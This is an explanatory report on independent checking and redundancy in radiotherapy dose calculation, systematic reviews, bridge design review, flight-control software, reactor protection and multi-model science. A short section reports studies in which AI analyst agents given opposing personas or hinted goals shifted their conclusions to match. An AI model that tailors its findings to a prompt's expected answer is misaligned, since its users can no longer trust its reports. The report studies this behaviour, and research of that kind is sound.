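Before radiotherapy, a treatment planning system calculates how much radiation the machine must deliver to give the patient the prescribed dose. This amount is measured in monitor units, and clinics have checked it with a second calculation since the 1950s, according to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans using Monte Carlo calculations*.

For a simple beam, the second calculation can be a short formula:

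monitor units = prescribed dose ÷ (dose per unit under reference conditions × correction factors)

The factors correct for the size of the beam, how the radiation scatters and the depth of the target. Suppose the prescribed dose is 200 centigray and the machine gives 1 centigray per unit under reference conditions. With correction factors of 1.02, 1.01 and 0.80, the formula gives 243 units. If the planning system gives 247, the two differ by just under 2%.

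Whether a 2% difference matters depends on the action level, the difference at which a physicist has to investigate. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) discusses action levels in *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy*, the report of its Task Group 114. The second calculation often uses a simpler method and simpler geometry than the planning system, so clinics can no longer expect the two results to match almost exactly. Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, in *Task Group No. 219* (2021), give similar guidance for intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which the machine varies the strength of the beam across the target. They also recommend ways for clinics to test the second program before using it and periodically afterwards.

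The two calculations may not be fully independent. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* points out that both generally need the same measurements of the machine's beam, so an error in those measurements can affect both.

### Recalculation against measurement

Clinics can also check a plan by delivering it to a detector and measuring the radiation. Kry, Glenn and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, found that measurement detected far fewer bad plans than a second calculation did, even though it involves the real machine.

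The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) tests clinics that want to join clinical trials. It has each clinic irradiate a dummy head and neck, then compares the dose inside it with the planned dose. The study used 339 of these results as an unusually good oracle to test whether the clinics' own measurements or IROC's recalculations of their plans would have predicted the failures.

In 2018, Kry presented an earlier analysis of 337 cases under the same title. Of the 18 that failed, the clinics' measurements flagged one, a sensitivity of 6%, and recalculation flagged 13, or 72%. With only 18 failures, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0% to 27% for measurement and from 47% to 90% for recalculation, but they don't overlap.

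Recalculation also raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage could have come from a stricter threshold. Kry compared the two methods across all thresholds, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Recalculation scored 0.79 and measurement 0.60. The 2019 analysis again found recalculation twelve times as sensitive at the usual thresholds. However, neither method was good at detecting modest errors, where the dose was poor but not bad enough to fail.

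Recalculation probably did well partly because it targets a common kind of error. Kerns, Stingo and colleagues, in *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors Are Present in the Majority of IROC-Houston Phantom Failures* (2017), had already found that the planning system had miscalculated the dose in most failures. IROC also used its own reference models of each type of machine, so a clinic's faulty beam measurements could not cause errors in both calculations. A clinic that supplies the same measurements to both programs may benefit less.

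Recalculation doesn't involve the treatment machine, so it can't reveal that the machine is delivering something other than the plan. According to Radformation, a company that sells radiotherapy software, the Task Group 219 report strongly advises clinics not to use a second calculation in place of their other checks on each patient's plan.

### Two people copying the same numbers

Researchers who write a systematic review collect every trial of a treatment and combine the results. To do this, they copy numbers from published papers, such as how many patients in each group had a side effect. Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues describe the recommended method in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*. Two reviewers extract the data separately, then settle any differences by discussion or with the help of a third person.

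Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, tested this on 100 postgraduate students. Each student was asked to extract four numbers from each of twenty published trials, ten of a drug and ten of a surgical treatment. The researchers then randomly paired 86 of the students to compare answers and discuss differences until they agreed. The 2023 preprint of the same study, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, also gives error rates for the individual numbers.

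| Share with an error | One student | Pair, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials, at least one number wrong | 65% | 45% |
| Surgical trials, at least one number wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Individual numbers, drug trials | 36% | 24% |
| Individual numbers, surgical trials | 34% | 21% |

Cross-checking removed about a third of the errors. If the students' errors had been independent, and every pair had settled on the right number whenever either student had it, only about 13% of the numbers from drug trials (36% × 36%) and 12% of those from surgical trials would still have been wrong. The actual shares were nearly twice as high. Eckhardt and Lee's result would explain this if some numbers were harder to find than others, but it could also be that some pairs settled on a wrong number when one student had the right one.

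The share of extractions with a numerical error fell from 52% before the discussions to 30% afterwards, but mismatching errors rose slightly, from 10% to 13%, which could be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether the numbers were correct and overlooked whether they had matched them to the right groups.

Experienced reviewers may make fewer errors than these students, who made many and were mostly reading papers in a foreign language. But an earlier review of six studies, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), also found error rates as high as 50%.

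The trial had no group of students who rechecked their own work, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from having a second person, or whether that person needs to work separately. Two earlier trials compared double extraction with having one person extract the data and another check it. In a 2006 trial by Buscemi and colleagues, the error rate was 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with a checker, but the checker method took about a third less time. In a 2018 trial by Li and colleagues, the rates were 15% and 16%. Working separately seems to catch only slightly more errors than an ordinary review, at least for copying numbers out of papers.

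### Why a narrow task helps

Independent recalculation works best when the task is narrow, the answer is a number and people have decided in advance how large a difference matters. When the task is narrow, both versions have to calculate the same thing, so a difference usually means that someone made a mistake. If the answers are numbers, a program can compare every value, and nobody has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

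The tolerance is harder to get right because it depends on how different the two methods are. Two programmers who follow the same specification should get the same blood pressure for patient 17, so even a small difference is worth investigating. But two methods of calculating a radiation dose can differ by a few percent when neither contains a mistake. A clinic has to ignore differences of that size, so it will also miss errors that small.

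The reservoir's owner would face the same problem. Two programs that both use the water-balance equation should agree to the millimeter, so comparing them would reveal almost any coding error. The equation and the statistical model might often differ by 20 cm because they use different methods, so the owner would have no reason to investigate a 14 cm gap, even if it came from the outdated survey.

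## How independent are the design checks for bridges, aircraft and reactors?

The checks range from a colleague going over the calculations to a separate firm reanalyzing the whole design. The rules usually require more separation between designer and checker where a failure could do more harm. But even a separate firm can miss an error if it doesn't examine the part of the design that contains it.

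### Four categories of bridge

In the early 1970s, structures in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed while builders were still putting them up. The British government responded by requiring a certificate that somebody had independently checked a design and its calculations. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a standard known as CG 300, sets out a modern form of this rule. (National Highways has since replaced the 2025 version.) It sorts structures into four categories:

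| Category | Typical bridge | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One span under 5 m, no departures from the standards | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 1 | One span of 5 m to just under 20 m, no departures from the standards | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 2 | Anything that fits no other category | A separate team, possibly in the same organization |
| 3 | A span over 50 m, post-tensioned concrete, or an unconventional design | A team from a separate organization |

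The checker has to build new analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, but the two may compare results as they go and may use the same method of analysis. The checker also reviews part of the designer's work, confirming that the designer has carried the calculations over correctly into the drawings.

Both analyses start from the same document, the approval in principle, which records the design criteria, including the standards and methods of analysis. The designer and the checker agree on it, and then the highway authority approves it. The authority does not review the calculations.

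A wrong assumption in this document, such as that a reservoir's gates always respond to commands, would therefore end up in both analyses. CG 300 offers some protection by requiring the checker to report anything in the document that seems to need changing. But a checker who has already agreed to an assumption may not think to question it.

### The joint that failed in Florida

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), describes both the design error and the independent review that missed it.

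The span was 174 feet (53 m) long and made of post-tensioned concrete, so CG 300 would have put it in category 3. Florida's rules also required a separate firm to review the design. They were stricter than the British rules in one respect, because the reviewer of such a design had to use a different program or method.

A single line of concrete diagonals and uprights connected the bridge's deck to its canopy. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees. At that angle, a diagonal pushes sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it presses down. The builders had cast member 11 onto a deck that had already hardened, so friction and the steel bars crossing the joint had to stop it from sliding. With the values that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, chose for friction and bonding, the design code's formula for the joint's strength comes to

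strength = 0.9 × (steel area × steel strength + clamping force)

up to a set maximum. The joint is adequate if its strength exceeds the sideways push. FIGG made mistakes on both sides of this comparison.

The bridge's weight pushes the joint sideways but also clamps it together. A cautious designer therefore raises the weight when calculating the push and lowers it when calculating the clamping force. FIGG raised it by 25% in both calculations. It also counted temporary loads, such as pedestrians, toward the clamping force. FIGG's figure for the joint's strength was about 20% higher than the one the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) calculated after the collapse.

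The mistake about the push was larger. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge, two of which represented the finished structure. The push was about 2,000 kips in one of these two models and less than 1,000 in the other (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). FIGG designed the joint for the lower figure, and NTSB could not determine why.

After the collapse, four FHWA staff members each modeled the bridge as it had stood that day, using four different software packages. Their results for the push ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips, so FIGG had underestimated it by about 46%. Together, FIGG's two mistakes made the joint's strength relative to its load look about 2.2 times what the FHWA's figures showed (1.2 ÷ 0.54).

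Before anyone outside FIGG looked at the design, two models of the same finished bridge disagreed by a factor of two about the joint that later failed. FIGG didn't act on this warning.

### Why the second firm missed it

FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016, Florida's transportation department told FIGG that the reviewer had to be a separate firm, so FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000 for what it called "a very thorough scope and creation of independent models". Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. The construction company, MCM, paid the fee, but FIGG chose and hired the firm that would review its design.

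Louis Berger built its own model in a different program, as the rules required. But it modeled only the finished bridge, not the stages of construction. It also calculated the forces in the diagonals and uprights without checking whether the joints could withstand them.

The reviewing engineer told investigators that the construction stages were outside the agreed scope. The engineer had suggested analyzing the joints, but said FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract, and noted that the applicable standards called for an analysis of the construction stages. The rules were less clear about joints, because Florida's manual called for a comprehensive verification but did not specifically require the reviewer to check every joint.

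The more important omission was probably the joints. One of FIGG's models of the finished bridge had already produced the high figure, so a reviewer might have found the problem without modeling any construction stages. Louis Berger had calculated the force in member 11, but to check the joint it would also have had to work out the sideways part of that force and compare it with the joint's strength.

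Louis Berger nevertheless certified that the plans met the requirements. It was not qualified to review complex concrete bridges. The transportation department had turned down the firm's application in 2013, but its website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified.

One more chance for an independent check came when cracks at the joint grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often consider acceptable. Nobody outside FIGG reviewed its plan to retighten the steel rods inside member 11, and the bridge collapsed just after workers had done so. A design change would have required a review, but FIGG considered the work a return to an earlier condition. NTSB considered it a change. People who update a world model after someone has checked it could make the same mistake.

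The NTSB named the inadequate review as a contributing cause of the collapse and recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint. The reviewer was a separate firm with its own model and different software, but a second model can only expose errors in what it calculates.

### Four programs or one?

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to write several versions of flight-control software. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two main types of flight-control computer, made by different manufacturers and using different processors. Each computer has one channel that moves the control surfaces and another that monitors the first. The two channels run different programs, so there are four programs in all. If the channels of one computer disagree, it switches itself off and another takes over. Airbus's engineers did not believe that testing could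 rule out every design error in software, so they wanted to make sure no single error could disable all the computers.

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the aircraft's computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communications. Each of the three main flight computers contains three different processors, but all nine run software from the same source program. In an online discussion, Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled that Boeing had used three compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. He wrote that whether this counted as diversity depended on how one defined the word.

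Different processors and compilers protect against a flaw in one chip or one compiler, but not against a mistake in the source program.

Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write separate programs. Its engineers later explained that the teams needed to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. Boeing decided to check one program thoroughly instead. The concern was realistic, because each answer could pass the same misunderstanding from the project's coordinators to every team. According to Bishop, teams in the NASA experiment with twenty programs asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the later flight-control experiment that Lyu helped run.

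The schedule may also have contributed. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the controls were so difficult to assemble and test that Boeing abandoned a "conservative development strategy" as it hurried to meet its deadline. The phrase may refer to the plan for separate programs. The final version of the main flight-control software still arrived 11 months late.

Regulators accept both approaches. In the United States and Europe, aircraft software developers normally follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which grades independence differently from CG 300. For software whose failure could cause a crash, someone other than the author has to meet 30 of the standard's 71 objectives. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, the same requirement applies to two of 26 objectives. The second person can work for the same company and usually examines the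 first person's work rather than writing another program.

DO-178C gives only limited credit for separately written versions. It warns that errors made before the teams separate can affect every version, and that developers usually can't measure how different the versions are or how much protection the differences provide. Developers therefore normally verify the software as thoroughly as its level requires and treat extra versions as additional protection. They may verify each version less thoroughly only if they can show that the resulting risk of losing the system is acceptable.

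### Assuming that every channel fails

A reactor protection system has an option that a flight computer lacks, because it can shut the reactor down. Designers can therefore use two versions and shut down whenever they disagree. Bishop compares this arrangement with a majority vote among three. Suppose that each version has a separate 90% chance of being free of faults and, pessimistically, that faulty versions always fail together. The pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty:

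0.1² = 1%

The vote is unsafe if at least two of the three are faulty:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The pair is safer even though it needs one version fewer, but it will cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

Shared requirements are a weak point here too. In a project that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a simple protection system. Every fault that researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from the requirements. Five of the faults were in only one program, but two were in two of the three programs, so a majority vote could have accepted the wrong output.

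Many protection systems use several identical channels instead, so one software error could disable all of them at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on such common-cause failures since 1993. Under this policy, an applicant assumes that an error has disabled the digital system, then reassesses each accident in the plant's safety analysis. This reassessment may use realistic assumptions rather than the usual pessimistic ones.

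If the plant would still keep radiation within the limits, the applicant doesn't need a backup for that accident. Otherwise, the applicant must provide a different means of protection and document why the same error is unlikely to disable it too. The backup doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment, but its quality must be good enough. Operators also need displays and manual controls that do not depend on the failed system.

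In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a more flexible policy in SECY-22-0076, and the Commission approved it with changes in May 2023. Applicants can still follow the older approach, but they may now use risk calculations to justify protective measures other than diversity. The staff added this option to the 2024 ninth revision of their review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19.

An applicant might, for example, assume that the common-cause failure happens and calculate how much it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. If the increase is small enough, less protection may be acceptable. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how independent the channels are, because it assumes they all fail together.

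### Who pays, and what does the checker redo?

The rules differ in how much the checker receives and how much somebody has to do again:

| Field | Who chooses or pays | Starting point | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bridges, category 3 | The designer proposes the checker and the authority has to agree | The approval in principle and the design | A separate structural analysis |
| The Florida bridge | The builder paid and the designer chose | The design plans and standards | A separate analysis with a different program |
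| Aircraft software | The manufacturer | The requirements, code and test results | Reviews and tests, but no second program |
| US reactor protection | The applicant pays and NRC staff review | The plant's safety analysis | An analysis of each accident with the digital system disabled |

In all four cases, the company that wants approval pays for at least part of the checking or has a say in who does it, so it may prefer a cheap or undemanding checker. The NRC limits that risk by having its own staff review the application and billing the applicant for their time. Under CG 300, the authority can reject the designer's choice of checker. Florida's transportation department could have rejected Louis Berger if it had checked its own records.

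None of these rules expresses independence as a probability. CG 300 specifies who may check a bridge but doesn't estimate how often the designer and the checker will make the same mistake. DO-178C treats the protection from different versions as usually unmeasurable.

Britain's nuclear regulator comes closest to putting a number on independence. In its safety assessment principles, it advises designers generally not to claim a common-cause failure rate lower than one in 100,000 demands for a redundant system, and it suggests a higher figure for complex or novel systems. The regulator describes this limit as a judgment about what the available data and methods can support. The limit restricts how much credit a designer can take for redundancy, but it doesn't measure how independent any two systems are.

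## What happens when scientists build models of the same thing separately?

Scientists who model the same thing separately often get results that differ by more than they expected, even when they start from the same data. Some differences come from programming mistakes. Others come from choices, such as which influences to include, that a programmer with a complete specification doesn't have to make. When the results agree, it may be because the models share code or ideas.

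### Nine packages and one seismic survey

Companies search for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. The recordings are so noisy that software has to process them before a geologist can interpret them. Rival companies developed this software in secret. By the early 1990s, about fifteen large Fortran packages implemented the same or similar published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts saw that this rivalry had created a ready-made N-version experiment, and they compared nine of the packages over four years.

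*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the method. All nine packages processed the same recordings, made at sea, with 14 published algorithms in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. A 46-page document specified every value a user could choose. After each step, the researchers scaled the outputs to the same maximum and calculated their average distance from their common mean.

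After the first step, which only converted the numbers to another format, the packages agreed to about 0.001%, as closely as their arithmetic allowed, apart from subtle errors in two of them. By the fourth step they differed by about 8%, and between the sixth and tenth steps by 30% to 100%. A compression step reduced the difference to about 20%, but it was back to around 100% by the time a geologist would start work. People can see a 5% difference in this kind of data with the naked eye. Experienced geologists confirmed that the nine results could lead to different conclusions about where the oil was, and Hatton warned that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

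Rounding can't explain this. When engineers had earlier run one package on different computers, the results agreed to four significant figures, while the nine packages agreed to about one. Some outputs were also shifted by one or two time steps, which usually means that a program started counting from the wrong place. The researchers corrected for these shifts before measuring the differences. Several times, they reported a discrepancy to the package's developers, who found a fault each time and removed the discrepancy by fixing it. They didn't trace every discrepancy, so some may have had other causes.

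They also compared 20 proprietary algorithms, for which each company modeled the same physical process in its own way. The packages differed two to seven times as much on these, and some of the extra difference presumably came from modeling choices rather than mistakes.

The differences weren't random either, since they tended to follow the patterns in the data and the results formed distinct clusters. No single package caused them all, because the package furthest from the rest changed from step to step. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that the developers had made similar mistakes. If so, averaging the nine results would not remove the errors, and two packages might agree only because they shared the same mistakes.

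### Twenty-nine answers to one question

The seismic developers started from the same equations, but the 29 teams in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) chose their own methods. Each team used the same dataset to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people had rated the skin tone of players whose photographs were available. The researchers expressed every team's answer as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

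The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, all in the same direction, and nine did not. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates were between 1.0 and 1.5, so the teams disagreed less than the full range suggests. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. Still, a soccer league that hired one of these teams at random would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of hearing that there was no significant effect.

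Bad analysis doesn't seem to explain the spread. The teams reviewed each other's methods before submitting their final answers, which should have brought those answers closer together. Neither the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the ratings they gave each other's work accounted for the differences.

The teams did allow for very different sets of other influences, 21 sets in all. Twenty teams allowed for a player's position and nine didn't. This choice can change the question a team is answering. Suppose that defenders get more red cards, and that players with darker skin are more often defenders. A team that ignores position measures the whole difference in red cards between players with darker and lighter skin, whatever causes it, while a team that allows for position tests whether referees treat darker- and lighter-skinned players in the same position differently. Both could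 be right, because the original question could be read either way.

How analysts measure things can matter more than which statistics they use. Wilson describes another project, by Schweinsberg and colleagues, in which analysts tested whether scientists' gender and professional status affect how much they talk in meetings. Each analyst decided how to measure status, for instance by job title or number of citations. Some found significant effects in opposite directions, and their choice of measures explained differences that their statistical choices did not.

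The 29 research teams in the soccer study also all used the same data, which recorded how many games each player had played but not how many minutes. If players with darker skin tended to play more minutes per game, they would have more time to get a red card. All 29 teams would then overestimate the effect of skin tone, however closely they agreed.

### AI agents as analysts

The soccer project took about 20 months. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar test in which 150 Claude Code agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, about $10 each. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how well the stock market works, using ten years of trading data for one fund. The agents first worked alone, then received written reviews from other AI systems, and finally saw the five highest-rated reports. They disagreed "much as the human teams do".

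*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied both the language model and the persona in the prompt, and used a separate AI auditor to reject analyses with clear flaws. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which reviews this work, the AI analysts' estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those in human studies, and 86% of the reports passed the audit. As with the soccer teams, then, most of the disagreement was between analyses that a reviewer would accept.

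The researchers also tried to classify the agents' decisions using a fixed list of types. About a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit the list, and in one example a decision that didn't fit changed the conclusion. A list of modeling choices written in advance is therefore likely to miss some that matter.

An AI analyst, unlike a human team, works from a prompt that somebody else wrote, and the prompt can influence its answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given personas with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Human researchers showed a similar pattern in an earlier study, where those who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support for the welfare state, while those who favored it tended to find the opposite in the same survey.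 However, two other studies cited in the 2026 paper found that merely hinting at the desired result shifts agents' estimates only modestly.

The spread among AI analysts therefore depends partly on who writes the prompts. A reservoir's owner could tell half the analysts that the dam is sound and the other half that it is dangerous. Their models would probably differ more, but the extra spread would not be evidence about the reservoir.

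Some of the spread is due to chance. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports a test of six language models at four temperature settings. Results differed even between runs with identical settings. The researchers recommend running every analysis many times, with models from at least two companies. They tested only code that the models wrote in one attempt, and agents that can run and correct their code may behave differently. Runs that give different answers can still share a mistake, as many of the faulty contest programs did.

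### Two models of one meltdown

Nobody knows the true odds ratio for red cards, so we can't tell which of the research teams analyzing the soccer data came closest to it. Engineers who compared two models of a nuclear meltdown didn't know the right answer either, but they found which assumption made the models give different results.

MAAP and MELCOR are two large programs that simulate severe reactor accidents. MAAP belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and MELCOR to Sandia National Laboratories. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, engineers used both to work out what had happened to the melted fuel in Unit 1. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) reports that the simulations differed greatly in how the fuel left the reactor vessel. In MAAP's simulation, hot and largely molten debris poured out within tens of seconds, while in MELCOR's,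 cooler and more solid debris came out over about an hour.

To find out why, Luxat, Hanophy and colleagues ran both programs on the same accident, modeled on Unit 1 (*MAAP-MELCOR Crosswalk Phase 1 Study*). The plant loses power, an emergency cooling system works for the first hour, and a relief valve sticks open after seven hours.

| Event | MAAP (hours) | MELCOR (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 3.2 | 2.7 |
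| Hydrogen starts to form | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| First fuel assemblies collapse | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Plate under the core starts to fail | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Shroud around the core fails | 8.5 | Never |
| Debris breaks through the vessel | 12.6 | 14.5 |

The programs agree fairly well until the core starts to break up. Before then, the timing depends mostly on how much heat the fuel produces and how fast that heat boils the water away, and both programs calculate these in similar ways.

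After that, the models differ mainly in what happens when molten material flows into a bed of broken fuel. In MAAP, it fills the gaps between the pieces, which leaves less surface for water and steam to cool. Crusts form, heat builds up above them, and a molten pool spreads sideways until it reaches the shroud. In MELCOR, the molten material freezes into more particles of a fixed size, so the gaps stay open and the debris keeps losing heat. The debris mostly falls straight down, and the plate under the core fails more than three hours earlier than in MAAP.

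Both assumptions are defensible. The developers had tested their programs against similar melting experiments, but these were much smaller than a reactor and couldn't show how a whole core would behave. Apart from the accident at Three Mile Island, they had little evidence from real reactors. The choice of assumption affects predictions of how much hydrogen forms and how quickly operators could bring a damaged core under control.

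Someone who compared only the times at which debris breaks through the vessel might have missed the problem. Luxat and colleagues call the two programs' times "remarkably similar", even though the programs reach them in different ways. Engineers had also reproduced the overall pressures and temperatures at Fukushima with both programs. Two reservoir models could likewise match the gauge records equally well and still disagree about a storm larger than any on record.

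The disagreement was useful in this case because it showed the people dismantling the plant which evidence to look for. Agreement can be less useful, as it was in a later international project called ARC-F. Engineers gave several programs the same starting conditions to simulate melted fuel eroding the concrete below the vessel. The results agreed better than before, but the programs still predicted that the erosion would continue without limit, and inspections of the site have found no sign of this.

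### Models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often average the predictions of many models, hoping the errors will partly cancel. But research centers build new models from their old ones and borrow parts from each other. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) looked for signs of this reuse in the models' output.

They took simulations of a climate with no outside changes and measured how much each pair of models differed in the way temperature or rainfall varied across the globe and over time. A program then grouped the most similar models, then the most similar groups, until it had built a family tree. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component.

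Knutti and two colleagues examined the next generation of models in a 2013 paper, also called *Climate model genealogy*. The new models matched observations better than the old ones, and the worst had disappeared. But most were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. Agreement between a new model and its predecessor is weak evidence that either is right.

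Researchers can't tell from a family tree based on output whether two models give similar results because they share code or because both are close to the truth. For that, they need to know where the code came from. If they do know, they can give each family of models equal weight in the average. With four near-copies and one unrelated model, for example, each copy would count for an eighth and the unrelated model for a half. This stops the most copied model from dominating the average, but it can't correct a mistake that both families make.

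In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how many independent models would contain as much information as 24 leading climate models. They compared how well the 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century, and used two methods to estimate this effective number. They found that it was much smaller than 24, and that each additional model contributed less than the one before. Some models came from the same institution, but this explained only part of the overlap, because all the models had some similarities. They concluded that scientists who treat the models as independent may be too confident in their predictions.

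### How many models are ten models worth?

A simple formula shows how much is lost when models are similar. Suppose n models predict the same quantity, and their errors average zero over many predictions. Each model's errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have the same correlation ρ. The covariance of two models' errors is then ρσ².

To get the variance of the models' average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then divide by n²:

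variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

If the average came from m models with uncorrelated errors, its variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, uncorrelated models. As n grows, m approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so with this correlation no number of models can be equivalent to more than 2 uncorrelated ones.

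| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 24 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 24 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, 24 models are worth only about seven independent ones. If a developer can lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1, three models will be worth more than any number of models with the old correlation.

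Averaging can reduce the error only so far because each model's error has two parts. One part, with variance ρσ², is common to all the models, and the other, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², is the model's own. Averaging reduces only the models' own errors. The spread between models also comes only from their own errors, because a common error moves all the predictions by the same amount.

The average of closely related models looks more accurate than it is. Suppose ten models predict the level of a reservoir, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 cm. An owner who assumes that their errors are independent would divide 10 cm by √10 and estimate the error of the average at about 3 cm, which is too low if the models are closely related.

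| Correlation of errors | Spread between the models | Owner's estimate of the average's error | True error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 3.2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 0.5 | 7.1 cm | 2.2 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 0.9 | 3.2 cm | 1.0 cm | 9.5 cm |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the owner's estimate falls to a third while the true error triples.

The formula describes the typical error of an average, not the chance that all the models miss the same flood. That chance depends on how the models perform in the worst storms, where their errors may be more correlated than usual. Estimating ρ, like estimating the difficulty function, requires cases with known answers. Climate scientists can use twentieth-century records, but the correlation may be different in a warmer climate.

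Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, provided that they predict the same quantity under the same conditions. If one model predicts a level of 9.7 m and another predicts 10.3 m for the same storm and gate settings, the owner knows without measuring anything that at least one of them is wrong by 30 cm or more. If both predict 9.9 m, the owner can't tell from the predictions alone whether they are wrong, or by how much.

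## Can diversity be forced through different formalisms, data and levels of abstraction?

Yes, but forcing the versions to differ in one of these protects only against errors that come from that one. Two models in different formalisms can still use the same outdated survey, and two models built from different data can both leave out the jammed gate.

The idea is older than electronic computers. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) quotes an 1834 article in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people. Lardner thought the check would be "still more decisive" if they used different methods. In 1837 Charles Babbage described a similar check for his calculating engine, in which he would arrange a complicated formula in two totally distinct ways and make a set of cards for each. If the results agreed, he would be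 "quite secure" of their accuracy. But both sets of cards would use the same constants, so a wrong constant would produce the same wrong answer in both calculations.

Avizienis writes that a software project can require different people, algorithms, development methods, programming languages, tools and tests for each version. All of these can differ while every team works from one specification. The most extreme option he describes is to write several specifications too.

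### Three specifications and six languages

In an experiment published in 1983, John Kelly and Avizienis tried to force diversity by using specifications of the same program in three languages: English, a semi-formal design language called PDL, and OBJ, a formal language based on algebra. Programmers wrote 18 versions from these specifications, all in one programming language. An ambiguous sentence in the English specification can mislead everyone who reads it, but programmers working from the OBJ specification don't read it.

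Only a few experimenters have used more than one specification. Bishop concludes from their results that fairly formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications, but he is less certain that using several specifications reduces the design mistakes that teams have in common. A project could get that first benefit by giving every team the formal specification.

Kelly and Avizienis's three specifications were "derived together", which helps to keep them equivalent but allows one misunderstanding of the user's needs to affect all three. Separate authors might avoid this, but their specifications might then describe different programs. Bishop thinks in practice a project would choose one good specification method, unless somebody could prove the different specifications were equivalent.

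Using different programming languages does even less to prevent faults that come from the specification. In an early experiment called KFK, three teams wrote reactor-shutdown software in three languages from one specification. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed only two of those 12 but 84 of the other 92, so more than half of the remaining 18 came from the specification. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

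The six-language flight-control experiment at UCLA, published in 1988, looks more encouraging, but its low number of shared faults may have had little to do with the languages. Bishop counts 93 faults, of which only two were common, each to two programs. One came from illegible text in the specification and the other from a failure to act on a change to it, so no choice of language would have prevented either. The teams also followed strict rules on isolation and communication, which may have helped keep the number of shared faults low. Across the experiments he reviews, Bishop sees little relationship between programming language and shared faults. Results with language models are also mixed.

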